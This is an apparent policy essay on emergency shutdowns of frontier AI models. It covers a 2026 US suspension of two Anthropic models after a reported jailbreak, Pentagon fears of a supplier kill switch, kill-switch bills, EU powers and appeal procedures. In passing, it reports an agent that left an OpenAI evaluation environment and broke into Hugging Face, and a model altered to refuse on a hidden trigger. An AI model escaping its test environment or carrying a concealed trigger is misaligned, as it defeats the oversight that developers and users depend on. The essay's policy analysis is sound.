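More notice would have reduced the harm to Americans, though not easily. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for affected companies, notes that people reach a model through internal tools, sales platforms and automated agents as well as by logging in. Even if Anthropic had checked every account holder's passport, it would not have known which employees of a corporate customer were using the model. Such checks would also have required many people to give up some privacy to enforce a restriction that lasted less than three weeks.

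Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* reports that when access to Fable 5 stopped, automated work froze partway through and companies hurried to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 remained available, so most customers lost the best model rather than all access to AI. Partners who used Mythos 5 to defend important software also lost access to it, even though the reported jailbreak concerned safeguards on Fable 5 that Mythos 5 was never meant to have. Their loss was probably greater, since Opus 4.8 is far worse at some of that work.

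### Two accounts of the danger

The government's public case came mostly from David Sacks, the Trump adviser who later criticised American safeguards for hampering defenders. The case, as Rozenshtein (2026) summarises it in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had demonstrated a serious jailbreak, Anthropic had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model, and export controls were a reluctant last resort. Sacks said the jailbreak unlocked the "operability of a cyber weapon". An official told Axios that other companies' models did not need the same treatment because none surpassed the level Mythos had set.

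Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials were also worried about who had access to an earlier Mythos model. The government had approved 111 organisations, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic promptly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. SK Telecom, which some news reports named as the company, said there was no basis for linking it with China.

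Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and the vulnerabilities minor, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Its later tests support the first point. Several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions ordinary defenders ask.

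These tests are good evidence that the answers in the report did not need a model as strong as Fable 5, but weaker evidence about what else the technique might have unlocked. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but the government has not published its own evaluation, so outsiders have only one side's measurements. A government that feared a broader vulnerability could reasonably have wanted the model offline while somebody checked. It is harder to see why this required a 90-minute deadline with no explanation, since the company best placed to check had not been told what the concern was.

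Anthropic said governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The order's legality was also disputed. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company without public notice. Kessler said that such letters don't need the agreement of the other departments that review licence applications. Fable 5's customers receive its answers but not its weights, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Bureau had issued three opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of cloud software as not an export. The restriction also covered the whole world, although one of the rules that the letter cited concerns military intelligence services in particular countries, such as China and Russia.

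Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it a weak defence to say that access amounts to handing over the technology because it makes distillation possible. The same regulations don't treat showing a foreigner a compiled program as a deemed export, even though a skilled person can work backwards from the program to its source code. Rozenshtein thought the government's authority was at least plausible, while Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Fortune it was on "very shaky legal ground". On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

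### A report as the trigger

Amazon's researchers reported what Fable 5 would do for a tester. Unlike a flag on an account, their report involved no accusation of misuse against any customer, so no customer could have avoided the suspension by behaving well or ended it by proving their innocence.

Nothing published suggests that Amazon's report was false or that Amazon wanted a shutdown. Testing a partner's product and reporting a flaw is responsible behaviour, and Jassy reportedly told Bessent that other companies' models were worrying too. Amazon competes with Anthropic but had also invested at least $13 billion in it. Punishing people for such reports would leave more flaws for criminals to find.

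Anthropic argues that every current safeguard has narrow jailbreaks. If that is right, even an accurate report of one in Fable 5 shows very little about whether Fable 5 is more dangerous than its competitors. The useful information is what the jailbreak unlocks and how easily somebody could use it.

Anthropic has since begun drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right, but it might score high on the last, because Anthropic itself called the technique simple. Part of the disagreement in June may therefore have been about which measure matters more, since a simple technique can alarm an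 official who doesn't yet know what it unlocks, even if an engineer considers it unimportant after seeing a much smaller model do the same thing.

When a shutdown follows a report so quickly, a less scrupulous company might also be tempted to exaggerate a real flaw in a rival's model. Independent testing is the obvious protection, but it spares legitimate users only if it finishes before the shutdown.

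### Access returns in stages

On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, allowing Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. The letter also exempted the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

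Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, Anthropic agreed in exchange to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to help write standards for later models. Fable 5 began to return on 1 July. It had been public for less than four days when the order was issued, and was then unavailable for more than 18 days.

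The model also came back with a stricter filter, a new classifier that Anthropic trained to block the reported technique and that does so more than 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure for the increase. By Anthropic's account, programmers lost the model for over two weeks and then faced more false positives, in order to block answers they could get from several other models. If the government was right about the danger, they gained some protection in return, but neither side has published enough to show how much.

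### Customers in other countries

The suspension cut off foreign customers, as they had long feared might happen. Al Carns, a member of Parliament, said that British hospitals, companies and researchers suddenly lost access to Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. The European Commission's spokesperson said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" (The Decoder, *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*).

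Elly Rostoum, writing for the think tank CEPA, concluded that the United States had shown it could use access to AI as a tool of foreign policy, without meaningful recourse for its allies. The episode does show that the government has this power, but it is poor evidence that anyone was using it for that purpose, because the order came from a dispute about one company's safeguards and affected Americans just as severely. Foreign customers did wait longer for access to be restored. The first list of approved users was American, and on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its international partners.

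Europe can't easily replace these suppliers. Nolan cites official estimates that the European Union gets more than 80% of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing from outside. Nolan also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the United States and China control about 90% of the world's AI computing power. The Commission had proposed tripling Europe's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation, would rather see Europe build smaller and more efficient models than try to match the American ones.

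A customer can prepare for a cut-off more cheaply by arranging a second supplier, but the choice of country matters. Suppose a supplier has a 2% chance each year of becoming unavailable for its own reasons, and its government has a separate 1% chance of restricting all the country's suppliers. The chance that a customer loses every supplier at some point in the same year is then:

| Arrangement | Chance of losing every supplier |
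|---|---|
| One supplier | 2.98% |
| Two suppliers in the same country | 1.04% |
| Two suppliers in different countries | 0.09% |

With two suppliers in one country, nearly all the remaining risk comes from that country's government. The June order named only Anthropic, so another American model would have worked as a backup that month. But two weeks later, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to partners whose names it had shared with the government, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

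The companies that switched to Chinese models escaped the American order, but access to a hosted Chinese model depends on the Chinese government. Running a downloaded open-weight model, as Hugging Face did in July, avoids depending on either government for access. A hospital that has tested its procedures with one model would still have to test them with the replacement, preferably before it has to switch.

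### The Pentagon's fear of its own supplier

In an earlier dispute, the US government was the customer, and it feared that Anthropic might disable or alter the AI its forces relied on. The Pentagon wanted a contract allowing it to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When negotiations failed, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which kept Claude out of defence contractors' work for the military.

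Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the decision on social media on 27 February, and a formal notice followed in early March, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), its main filing in the appeal court in Washington. The Pentagon had made two designations under different laws, which is why two courts later reached opposite results.

The Pentagon argued in a filing that Anthropic could disable its technology or "preemptively alter the behavior of its model" before or during military operations if the company felt its red lines were being crossed, according to Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, answered that the company had never been able to stop Claude working, change how it functioned or shut off access during military operations, according to AI News' *Anthropic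 Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026). In April, Anthropic told the appeal court that it had no kill switch, that it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude after deployment, and that the Pentagon could test each model before deploying it (Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) summarises the filing).

S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon* reports that at a hearing in San Francisco, Anthropic's lawyer said the company could not alter Claude once it was running on government systems. The government's lawyer did not dispute this, but the government was worried about future updates. Judge Rita Lin asked why questioning how the Pentagon worked should create suspicion that a company "might build in a kill switch".

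The worry about updates is harder to answer than the one about a remote switch. A copy of a model on an isolated military network can't receive an order to stop, but before delivery its maker could have trained it to refuse certain tasks. The Pentagon's tests would probably catch an ordinary refusal but might miss one that appeared only in rare circumstances, as with the altered model described earlier, which refused whenever it met a hidden trigger. Anthropic's short-lived hidden safeguard in Fable 5 shows that a supplier may deliberately weaken some answers, although that measure was disclosed and applied to a hosted service. None of this is evidence that Anthropic had tampered with the military's copies of Claude or planned to.

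Lin provisionally blocked one designation on 26 March. The *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* found that the Pentagon had given Anthropic no notice or chance to respond, and had skipped steps Congress required, including considering less intrusive measures. Lin struck down the designation in August, noting that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic even after calling it a risk (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)).

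The Washington court upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority accepted that the fear was reasonable, which is a lower standard than finding that Anthropic could or would have switched Claude off. Anthropic said it was considering further review. Contractors that had no dispute with Anthropic still can't use Claude for Pentagon work, because of what the company might do to a future version of the model.

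### China's questions about Nvidia's H20

Chinese officials raised a similar suspicion about hardware a year earlier. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain possible security risks in the H20, an AI chip designed to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers who wanted location tracking in exported chips, and said American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor (a concealed way into a system).

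Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches. In a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that they should not contain them either, because hackers and hostile governments would try to use any built-in control. Reber distinguished such controls from a phone's remote-wipe function, which the owner chooses to turn on.

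Nobody has publicly shown the denial to be false. But buyers can't easily check it, because a modern chip has tens of billions of transistors and runs firmware that customers can't fully inspect. Nvidia's signature check keeps intruders from installing firmware, but Nvidia could still sign an update that restricted the chip. A supplier could therefore add a kill switch to a chip that was sold without one, unless the owner had disconnected the chip or declined the update.

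The dispute affected buyers even without proof. In the following weeks, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20. They may also have wanted to help Chinese chipmakers, so their action doesn't show how seriously they took the security risk. But they could cite real American proposals, and when a government openly discusses adding off-switches to exported chips, foreign customers have a reason to doubt the chips they already have. Nvidia's later decision to require location software for some overseas customers may add to those doubts, though the software's stated purpose is audits, not shutdowns.

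### Have intruders captured built-in access before?

Telephone networks provide some support for Reber's argument that outsiders will eventually get hold of any built-in control. Many countries require phone companies to be able to tap a customer's line when a court or another authority orders it. At least two groups of intruders have exploited this capability, known as lawful interception.

The first case was in Greece, where unknown intruders tapped about 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's network in 2004 and 2005, including the prime minister's. *The Athens Affair* (2007), by the computer scientists Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis, reconstructs how they did it. The network's Ericsson switches had two separate parts for lawful interception. One copied the calls, and the other let staff order taps and kept a record of them. Vodafone had received the first part in a software upgrade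 but had not bought the second. The intruders installed their own software, which used the copying function directly and sent the calls to prepaid phones. Vodafone's staff had no screen that would have shown the taps.

The taps were discovered only because the intruders made a mistake. In January 2005, an update to their software stopped some text messages from arriving. Customers complained, and in the investigation that followed, Ericsson found the hidden program. Vodafone removed it in March, before the authorities could trace who was listening. Removing it probably protected the victims from further eavesdropping, but it also warned the intruders and destroyed evidence.

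The second case is Salt Typhoon, security researchers' name for a group of hackers linked to the Chinese state. In November 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that hackers affiliated with China had broken into several telecommunications companies. They said the hackers had stolen call records, intercepted the communications of a small number of people (mostly in government or politics), and copied information related to court-ordered surveillance requests. The agencies did not say that the hackers had used the lawful-interception systems to order their own taps.

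The Greek case is the stronger evidence for Reber's claim. The switches already had a way to copy calls, and nobody was watching it, so the intruders didn't have to invent one. In the American case, the hackers got into the networks largely through known flaws in ordinary equipment, and would have stolen the call records even if no interception system had existed. They also obtained interception data, potentially including the names of people American investigators were watching.

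The two cases show that nobody can promise that only authorised people will ever use an interception system. They can't show how often such captures happen, because hundreds of phone companies have had these systems for decades and a capture that nobody noticed would not be on record.

### Where AI differs from a telephone network

The Greek case applies most closely to unused controls built into every copy of a product. If manufacturers put a licensing module in every AI chip, many owners would have the module without using or monitoring it, as Vodafone did. The American case applies better to AI companies' records. An intruder could learn from a list of flagged requests which customers are testing which systems for weaknesses, and might find that more useful than the ability to cut off anyone's access.

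The comparison is weaker for the off-switch itself. An eavesdropper can stay hidden for months and gains more the longer nobody notices, but someone who disables a model reveals the attack as soon as it works, and the operator can start to repair the damage. Hidden degradation is an exception, because an intruder could benefit for a long time from lowering the quality of a rival's answers. Disabling a hosted model also doesn't require a special backdoor, since the supplier can always turn off its own servers. Removing a built-in control would therefore not remove the danger that an intruder gains control of the servers.

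AI services are also much more concentrated than phone service. If an intruder has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of capturing any given supplier's controls, and the suppliers in each market are the same size, then 500 phone companies would suffer about ten captures in 20 years, each affecting 0.2% of customers. With five AI suppliers, the chance of even one capture in 20 years would be less than 10%, but it would affect 20% of customers. The expected harm is the same in both cases, at 2% of customers over 20 years, but a country can cope with a series of small failures far more easily than with one that affects a fifth of its users on the same day.

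The telephone cases provide no evidence about overreach, because the people who exploited the access had no right to it. In June 2026, the Commerce Secretary signed the letter, Anthropic knew it was genuine, and the customers lost access without any intruder taking control. Better passwords, split keys and closer monitoring might have stopped the intruders in Athens, but they would not have stopped an order from the supplier's own government.

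## Who decides, on what evidence, and how a decision is reversed

An order from the right official to the right company can still rest on a mistake, and the procedure determines whether anyone notices in time. LawAI called it a serious problem that the government was restricting AI companies without due process and through powers "not designed with anything like frontier AI systems in mind", and urged Congress to legislate. Members of Congress have since proposed several procedures, and the European Union has one in force. These procedures differ greatly in what they offer a customer who did nothing wrong.

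### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the break-in at Hugging Face. At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, with its main terms unchanged, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wants it passed before this Congress ends in early January, after which it would have to be reintroduced.

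The bill covers AI systems whose training would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue requirement excludes a new model, which had no revenue the year before. Fable 5 would have fallen outside the bill in June 2026 unless officials counted it as part of an older Claude system. The Department of Homeland Security would update the definitions every year and could close this gap.

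Covered companies would have to be able to stop a system from answering, cut off users' access to it, or shut it down. They would also have to be able to suspend any account, user or "use pattern" that the company or the department identifies as posing a risk of a serious incident, a breach of the law, or a breach of the company's own terms of service. A use pattern is a description of behaviour, such as scanning hospital networks for weaknesses, so a suspension could reach everyone who fits it, including people whom hospitals pay to do the scanning.

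The power to give orders is narrower than this list of abilities. The department could issue an emergency order only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred, which means one of the following, outside testing:

- Something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
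- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss of control.

Only the second requires any harm. The bill is mainly about AI systems that misbehave on their own, and it isn't clear whether a person's misuse counts. A jailbroken model that helps a criminal is pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, so an official could call every successful jailbreak a loss of control. O'Grady (2026) objects in *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* that the bill gives the government far too much discretion over what counts as a frontier AI risk, and this definition is a good example.

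In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's office presents the bill as an answer to both the Hugging Face break-in and the June suspension of Anthropic's models. Neither clearly falls under the bill, which exempts red-teaming (testing a system by attacking it). Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 jailbreak by testing the model, and the attack on Hugging Face began inside an OpenAI evaluation. The department could argue that the bill still covers the Hugging Face attack, because it defines red-teaming as something done in a controlled environment, and the agent had left that environment. But the attack might still be exempt as "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

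### What happens after an order

An emergency order would proceed as follows.

1. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of CISA, consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, decides that a covered incident has occurred, and orders the company to act.
2. The company carries out the order as soon as practicable. It preserves the model's weights and records, and tells operators and users about the order and its likely effect on them, so far as it can.
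3. The company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider. The order stays in force meanwhile.
4. The department has five days to answer. If it doesn't, the law treats its silence as a refusal.
5. The company has 60 days from the order to petition the federal appeals court in Washington.

The order has no end date, and the department has no duty to lift it when the danger passes. The bill requires a hearing before the department fines a company for disobeying, but not before it orders a shutdown. The fine could reach $20 million a day, or $1.2 billion over the 60 days in which the company could go to court. Nothing penalises a company for cutting off more customers than the order requires, and a cautious company might well do so, as Anthropic did in June.

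The AI Kill Switch Act contains some protection for users. An order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. When writing its rules, the department must consider a graduated approach, which could mean slowing a system down, removing one capability, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. The bill's term for this approach, "deployment-corrections framework", is the one O'Brien and colleagues used for the scheme described at the start. The department must also consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules. The section on emergency orders doesn't mention that risk, so an official deciding whether to shut down a model has no express duty to ask which hospitals use it.

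Users would have no appeal under the bill. They might sue under general administrative law, as one of Anthropic's customers did in June, but they would have trouble finding out what they were accused of doing. The notice must describe the order and its effect on them but need not include the evidence, and freedom-of-information requests would not cover non-public information that companies submit under the bill. If a customer complained to the developer, its staff could not overrule the department, which would have to hear only from the developer.

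Users could have even less protection if the department acts without issuing an order. Suppose it identifies a customer as risky and mentions this to the developer. The bill doesn't clearly oblige the developer to suspend the customer, but many companies would. The customer would then not get the required notice, Congress would not get the report that must follow an order, and the developer would have no order to appeal.

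O'Grady's main objection is that a mandatory kill switch is a deliberate weakness that attackers will find. O'Grady compares it to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in government access. Researchers found a serious flaw in it a year later. The analogy is weak for hosted models, which developers can already turn off, but stronger for systems that run on a customer's premises, where someone would have to build a new remote control. O'Grady also says the Chip Security Act mandates a kill switch for chips, which its June text expressly did not do.

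### Other American proposals

The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on the same day as Lieu's bill, would give the emergency power to the Secretary of Commerce. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a Canary Institute commentary, describes the bill's terms. The Secretary would need a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, meaning at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary could renew an order only on a fresh finding. The government would have to prove its case at a fast hearing, and the Secretary would have to lift the order once the risk had passed.

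This is much better for legitimate users, although, as under Lieu's bill, they would not be a party to the hearing. A mistaken order would eventually lapse by itself. According to the commentary, the FRONTIER Act would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of catastrophic risk. That would make it harder to repeat the June suspension, although an administration could still try to justify an export order on other grounds.

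The FRONTIER Act is weaker on gathering evidence. According to the commentary, it grants no power to demand documents or testimony, whereas Lieu's bill lets the department investigate and issue subpoenas. Without the power to demand a developer's logs, a Secretary who must prove a catastrophic risk may have to rely on what the developer volunteers or a competitor reports. Combining the investigative powers in Lieu's bill with the FRONTIER Act's time limits and burden of proof would be better than passing either bill alone.

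A third bill would require kill switches but leave the decision with companies. John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, tried to pass it without a full vote on 16 September, and Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Kennedy's bill would not give the government a new power over customers, but it also wouldn't protect customers from the company.

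*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) mostly calls for the government to intervene earlier. It outlines legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories, and allow the government to block risky training. Stopping a model before release doesn't interrupt a hospital that is using an older one, though it may delay something that would have helped patients. It also gives testers time to examine the evidence before anyone depends on the model. An emergency procedure would still be necessary, because some dangers will come to light only after release. Amodei runs Anthropic, which was the target of the June order and so has an interest in how the government may use such powers.

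### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind that chatbots and coding tools run on. Article 93 allows it to ask a provider to comply with the rules, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For AI systems, the Act's definition of a recall includes disabling their use. A provider that ignores such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

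The evidence the Commission needs depends, oddly, on the measure. Before asking for measures to reduce a risk, it must have evaluated the model and found a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU. The clause on restricting or withdrawing the model doesn't repeat this condition and only requires the Commission to consider the step "necessary and appropriate", although EU law would also require it to be proportionate.

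The procedure is otherwise slower than anything proposed in Washington and protects the provider more. Article 94 gives the provider the rights in the EU's general law on market surveillance. The Commission must state its exact grounds and normally give the provider at least 10 working days to respond before it acts. In an emergency it can act first, but must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The provider can also challenge the decision in the EU's courts within about two months and ask them to suspend it in the meantime.

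These rights belong to the provider. A customer could challenge the decision in court only if it showed that the decision concerned it directly and individually, and most customers of a widely used model would probably fail that test. A business that builds on a model can complain to the Commission's AI Office that the provider has broken the rules, but that doesn't help if its complaint is about the Commission.

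The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has more promising rules for customers whose supplier has suspended them, but those rules may not cover AI services. Article 17 requires hosting services to give reasons when they suspend an account over illegal content or a breach of their terms. Articles 20 and 21 add a free internal complaint, which software alone may not decide, and access to an outside dispute body. These two articles apply only to online platforms, which the law defines as services that store users' information and spread it to the public, so they don't cover an API that answers one company in private. Article 17 applies to all hosting services, but a service must store information at the user's request to count as one. A chatbot that keeps uploaded files may qualify, while an API that deletes each request after answering probably does not. A business customer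 would be unwise to rely on any of these rights without a clear ruling.

### When the developer hears the appeal

Most wrongly restricted users therefore depend on the developer's own procedure, such as OpenAI's seven-day limit on suspensions or Anthropic's appeal form. These procedures are open to customers whom the proposed government procedures would not cover, and a developer that keeps logs can check a complaint against them.

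The developer also judges appeals against its own decisions. It loses a subscription if it wrongly bans a customer, but it could face a public scandal or a government order if it reinstates an attacker, so it will tend to err on the side of keeping people out. To be useful, an appeal must be reviewed by a person who did not make the first decision and who can accept evidence from outside the logs, such as a contract showing that a client hired the user to test its network.

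The customer also needs to know what they are accused of in order to respond. The Codex user's warning didn't specify which request had caused it. A developer worried about revealing its detection methods could at least give the date, the category of suspected misuse, and the account or program involved. These details would let an honest company find the employee or software responsible, while telling an attacker little new.

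### Judges and joint control

Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a US federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without notifying the other side if sworn facts show that immediate and irreparable harm would occur before that side could be heard. The order expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause, normally for no more than another 14. Anyone bound by the order can give two days' notice, or less if the judge agrees, and ask the judge to lift it.

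None of the bills gives a judge the first decision on a shutdown, but this rule is a useful model because it allows a quick order and keeps a hasty one from lasting. Its weakness is that a judge who hears only the government's experts, late at night and on a subject as technical as a jailbreak, will probably trust them, so the short time limit matters more than the judge's first impression.

A decision could also require several parties to agree, as in FlexHEG, the proposal for sealed processors that enforce rules on AI chips. Aarne and Petrie's safeguards against abuse include joint signatures on any rule change, processors built by rival sides, and permanent permission for approved tasks. Permanent permission protects owners directly, while the first two safeguards mainly protect governments from each other. An owner such as a hospital has no vote, so governments could agree on a rule that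 is bad for it.

Requiring officials to agree also makes wrongful shutdowns less likely but restoring access harder. Suppose three officials each have a 5% chance of wrongly believing that a model is dangerous. If any one of them can disable it, the chance of a wrongful shutdown is about 14%, but if two must agree, it falls to 0.7%. The protection is smaller if all three rely on the same faulty report. If each official then has a 50% chance of being reachable over a weekend, the chance of restoring access is 50% when two must agree and 87.5% when one is enough. Of these rules, the best for legitimate users would require two officials to disable a model and one to restore it, though this would also let a single corrupt official undo a justified shutdown.

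| Decider | Evidence needed | Who is told | How long it lasts | Who may appeal | Who restores access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, under OpenAI's cyber rules | Suspicious activity above a threshold | The customer | Up to seven days | The customer, through support | The developer |
| Homeland Security, under the AI Kill Switch Act | A decision that a covered incident has occurred | The developer, and users where practicable | No limit | The developer | The department or a court |
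| Commerce, under the FRONTIER Act | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | The developer | 45 days, then 90, renewable | The developer, at a hearing | Commerce, or expiry |
| European Commission, under the AI Act | Stated grounds that the step is necessary and appropriate | The provider | No fixed limit | The provider | The Commission or a court |
| US judge, by temporary order | Sworn facts showing immediate, irreparable harm | Those bound by the order | 14 days, extendable | Those bound by the order | The judge, or expiry |
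| Several states, under FlexHEG | Whatever the signers accept | Chip owners, through an update | Until the states change the rule | A state, by seeking another vote | Enough states to pass a new rule |

### The case for speed and secrecy

An attack can be over before a hearing starts. The agent that broke into Hugging Face took a weekend, so 10 working days' notice would have been useless. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, argues in the press release from Lieu's office that AI systems will soon be able to run attacks "at machine speed". In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei makes the related point that AI can change completely in the years Congress may take to act, but he also accepts that governments have grave powers and usually shouldn't use them hastily.

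Acting quickly also means acting on thin evidence, which can be reasonable. Suppose an official thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is helping an attack that will do $2 billion of damage over the next week. Shutting the model down would prevent the attack but cost honest customers $70 million. The expected damage of leaving it running is $100 million, so the shutdown is worthwhile even though the official is 95% sure that the model isn't helping an attack.

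Secrecy also has advantages. A suspect who learns what gave them away can delete evidence, open another account or change methods. In the Greek telephone case, Vodafone removed the hidden software, which alerted the intruders before the police could trace them. A developer may also be unable to explain a decision without revealing a weakness it has not yet fixed.

### The case for notice, review and expiry

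The official has to redo the calculation as evidence comes in. If three days of investigation turn up nothing and the chance of an attack falls to 1%, the expected damage over the following week is $20 million. Another week of shutdown still costs customers $70 million, so the official should restore access, even though the original decision was right. A good emergency procedure can therefore be quick to start, provided that somebody has to justify continuing the shutdown.

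Automatic expiry changes what happens when nobody acts. Suppose 10 developers petition Homeland Security in the same week and its staff can examine only four cases in five days. Under Lieu's bill, the other six petitions would fail, however strong their arguments. If the orders expired instead, all six models would return, possibly including a dangerous one. A safer compromise would be to send undecided cases to an independent reviewer and reduce the restrictions in the meantime, for example by restoring access for customers whose identity and work the developer has already checked.

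An expiry date protects users if it applies to an order to disable a model, because they get the model back when the order expires. Some proposals instead put the expiry date on a permission, such as a chip licence or a version of FlexHEG's rules, which does nothing to protect users because they lose the use of the chip when it expires.

The case for secrecy is much stronger for the evidence than for the restriction itself. An attacker will notice when a model stops answering, so hiding the restriction gains little unless the developer lets the model keep answering badly, which harms people who rely on the answers. Honest customers need to know at once that the fault isn't in their own software and that they should switch to a backup. A sensible rule would require immediate notice of the restriction, let the authorities withhold the reasons for a few days, and give an independent reviewer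 the full evidence from the start.

### A hospital software firm on a Friday evening

Suppose a small firm sells prescription-checking software to 30 hospitals and runs it on a hosted model. The software sends the model thousands of queries about lethal doses. At 6 p.m. on a Friday, somebody mistakes the queries for planning for a mass poisoning and cuts the firm off. The table assumes that each procedure applies to the firm's model and that whoever makes the decision accepts the queries as evidence of a planned poisoning.

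| Procedure | Soonest return | Return if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Developer with OpenAI's seven-day limit | Friday night, if support sees the mistake | The next Friday |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Whenever the department grants the developer's petition | No date |
| FRONTIER Act | When the government loses the hearing or lifts the order | A Monday, 45 days later |
| European Commission, ordinary case | The firm keeps access for at least two weeks | No date once a restriction begins |
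| European Commission, urgent case | After the prompt review | No date |
| US judge's temporary order | Monday, if the developer files on Saturday | Friday, two weeks later |
| FlexHEG | When enough states approve a new rule | No date |

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the firm could not petition by itself, because the order isn't addressed to it and it earns far too little from the model to be a covered company. It would first have to persuade the developer to take up its case. If the developer petitioned at 7 p.m. that Friday and got no answer, the petition would count as refused at 7 p.m. on Wednesday. If it waited until the deadline on Sunday evening, that would happen the following Friday. The developer could go straight to court instead, but it might not want to fight the government over one small customer.

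Under the developer's seven-day limit, the firm would regain access without anybody having found the mistake. Its software would then send the same questions and could trigger another suspension. Restoring access properly means recording why the flag was wrong and telling the classifier's operators, so that the firm doesn't have to appeal every week.

A fallback model may help the firm more than a faster appeal. If the developer moved the firm to an older model that did 80% of the job, it would lose the equivalent of 1.4 days of service during a seven-day restriction. With no fallback, it would lose 3.5 days even if an appeal halved the outage. The hospitals would have to test the older model beforehand, since a prescription checker that misses one interaction in five could be more dangerous than no checker if doctors trusted it as before. O'Brien and colleagues' list of safety-critical customers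 would also help, but only if the developer knew in advance that a small software firm served 30 hospitals.

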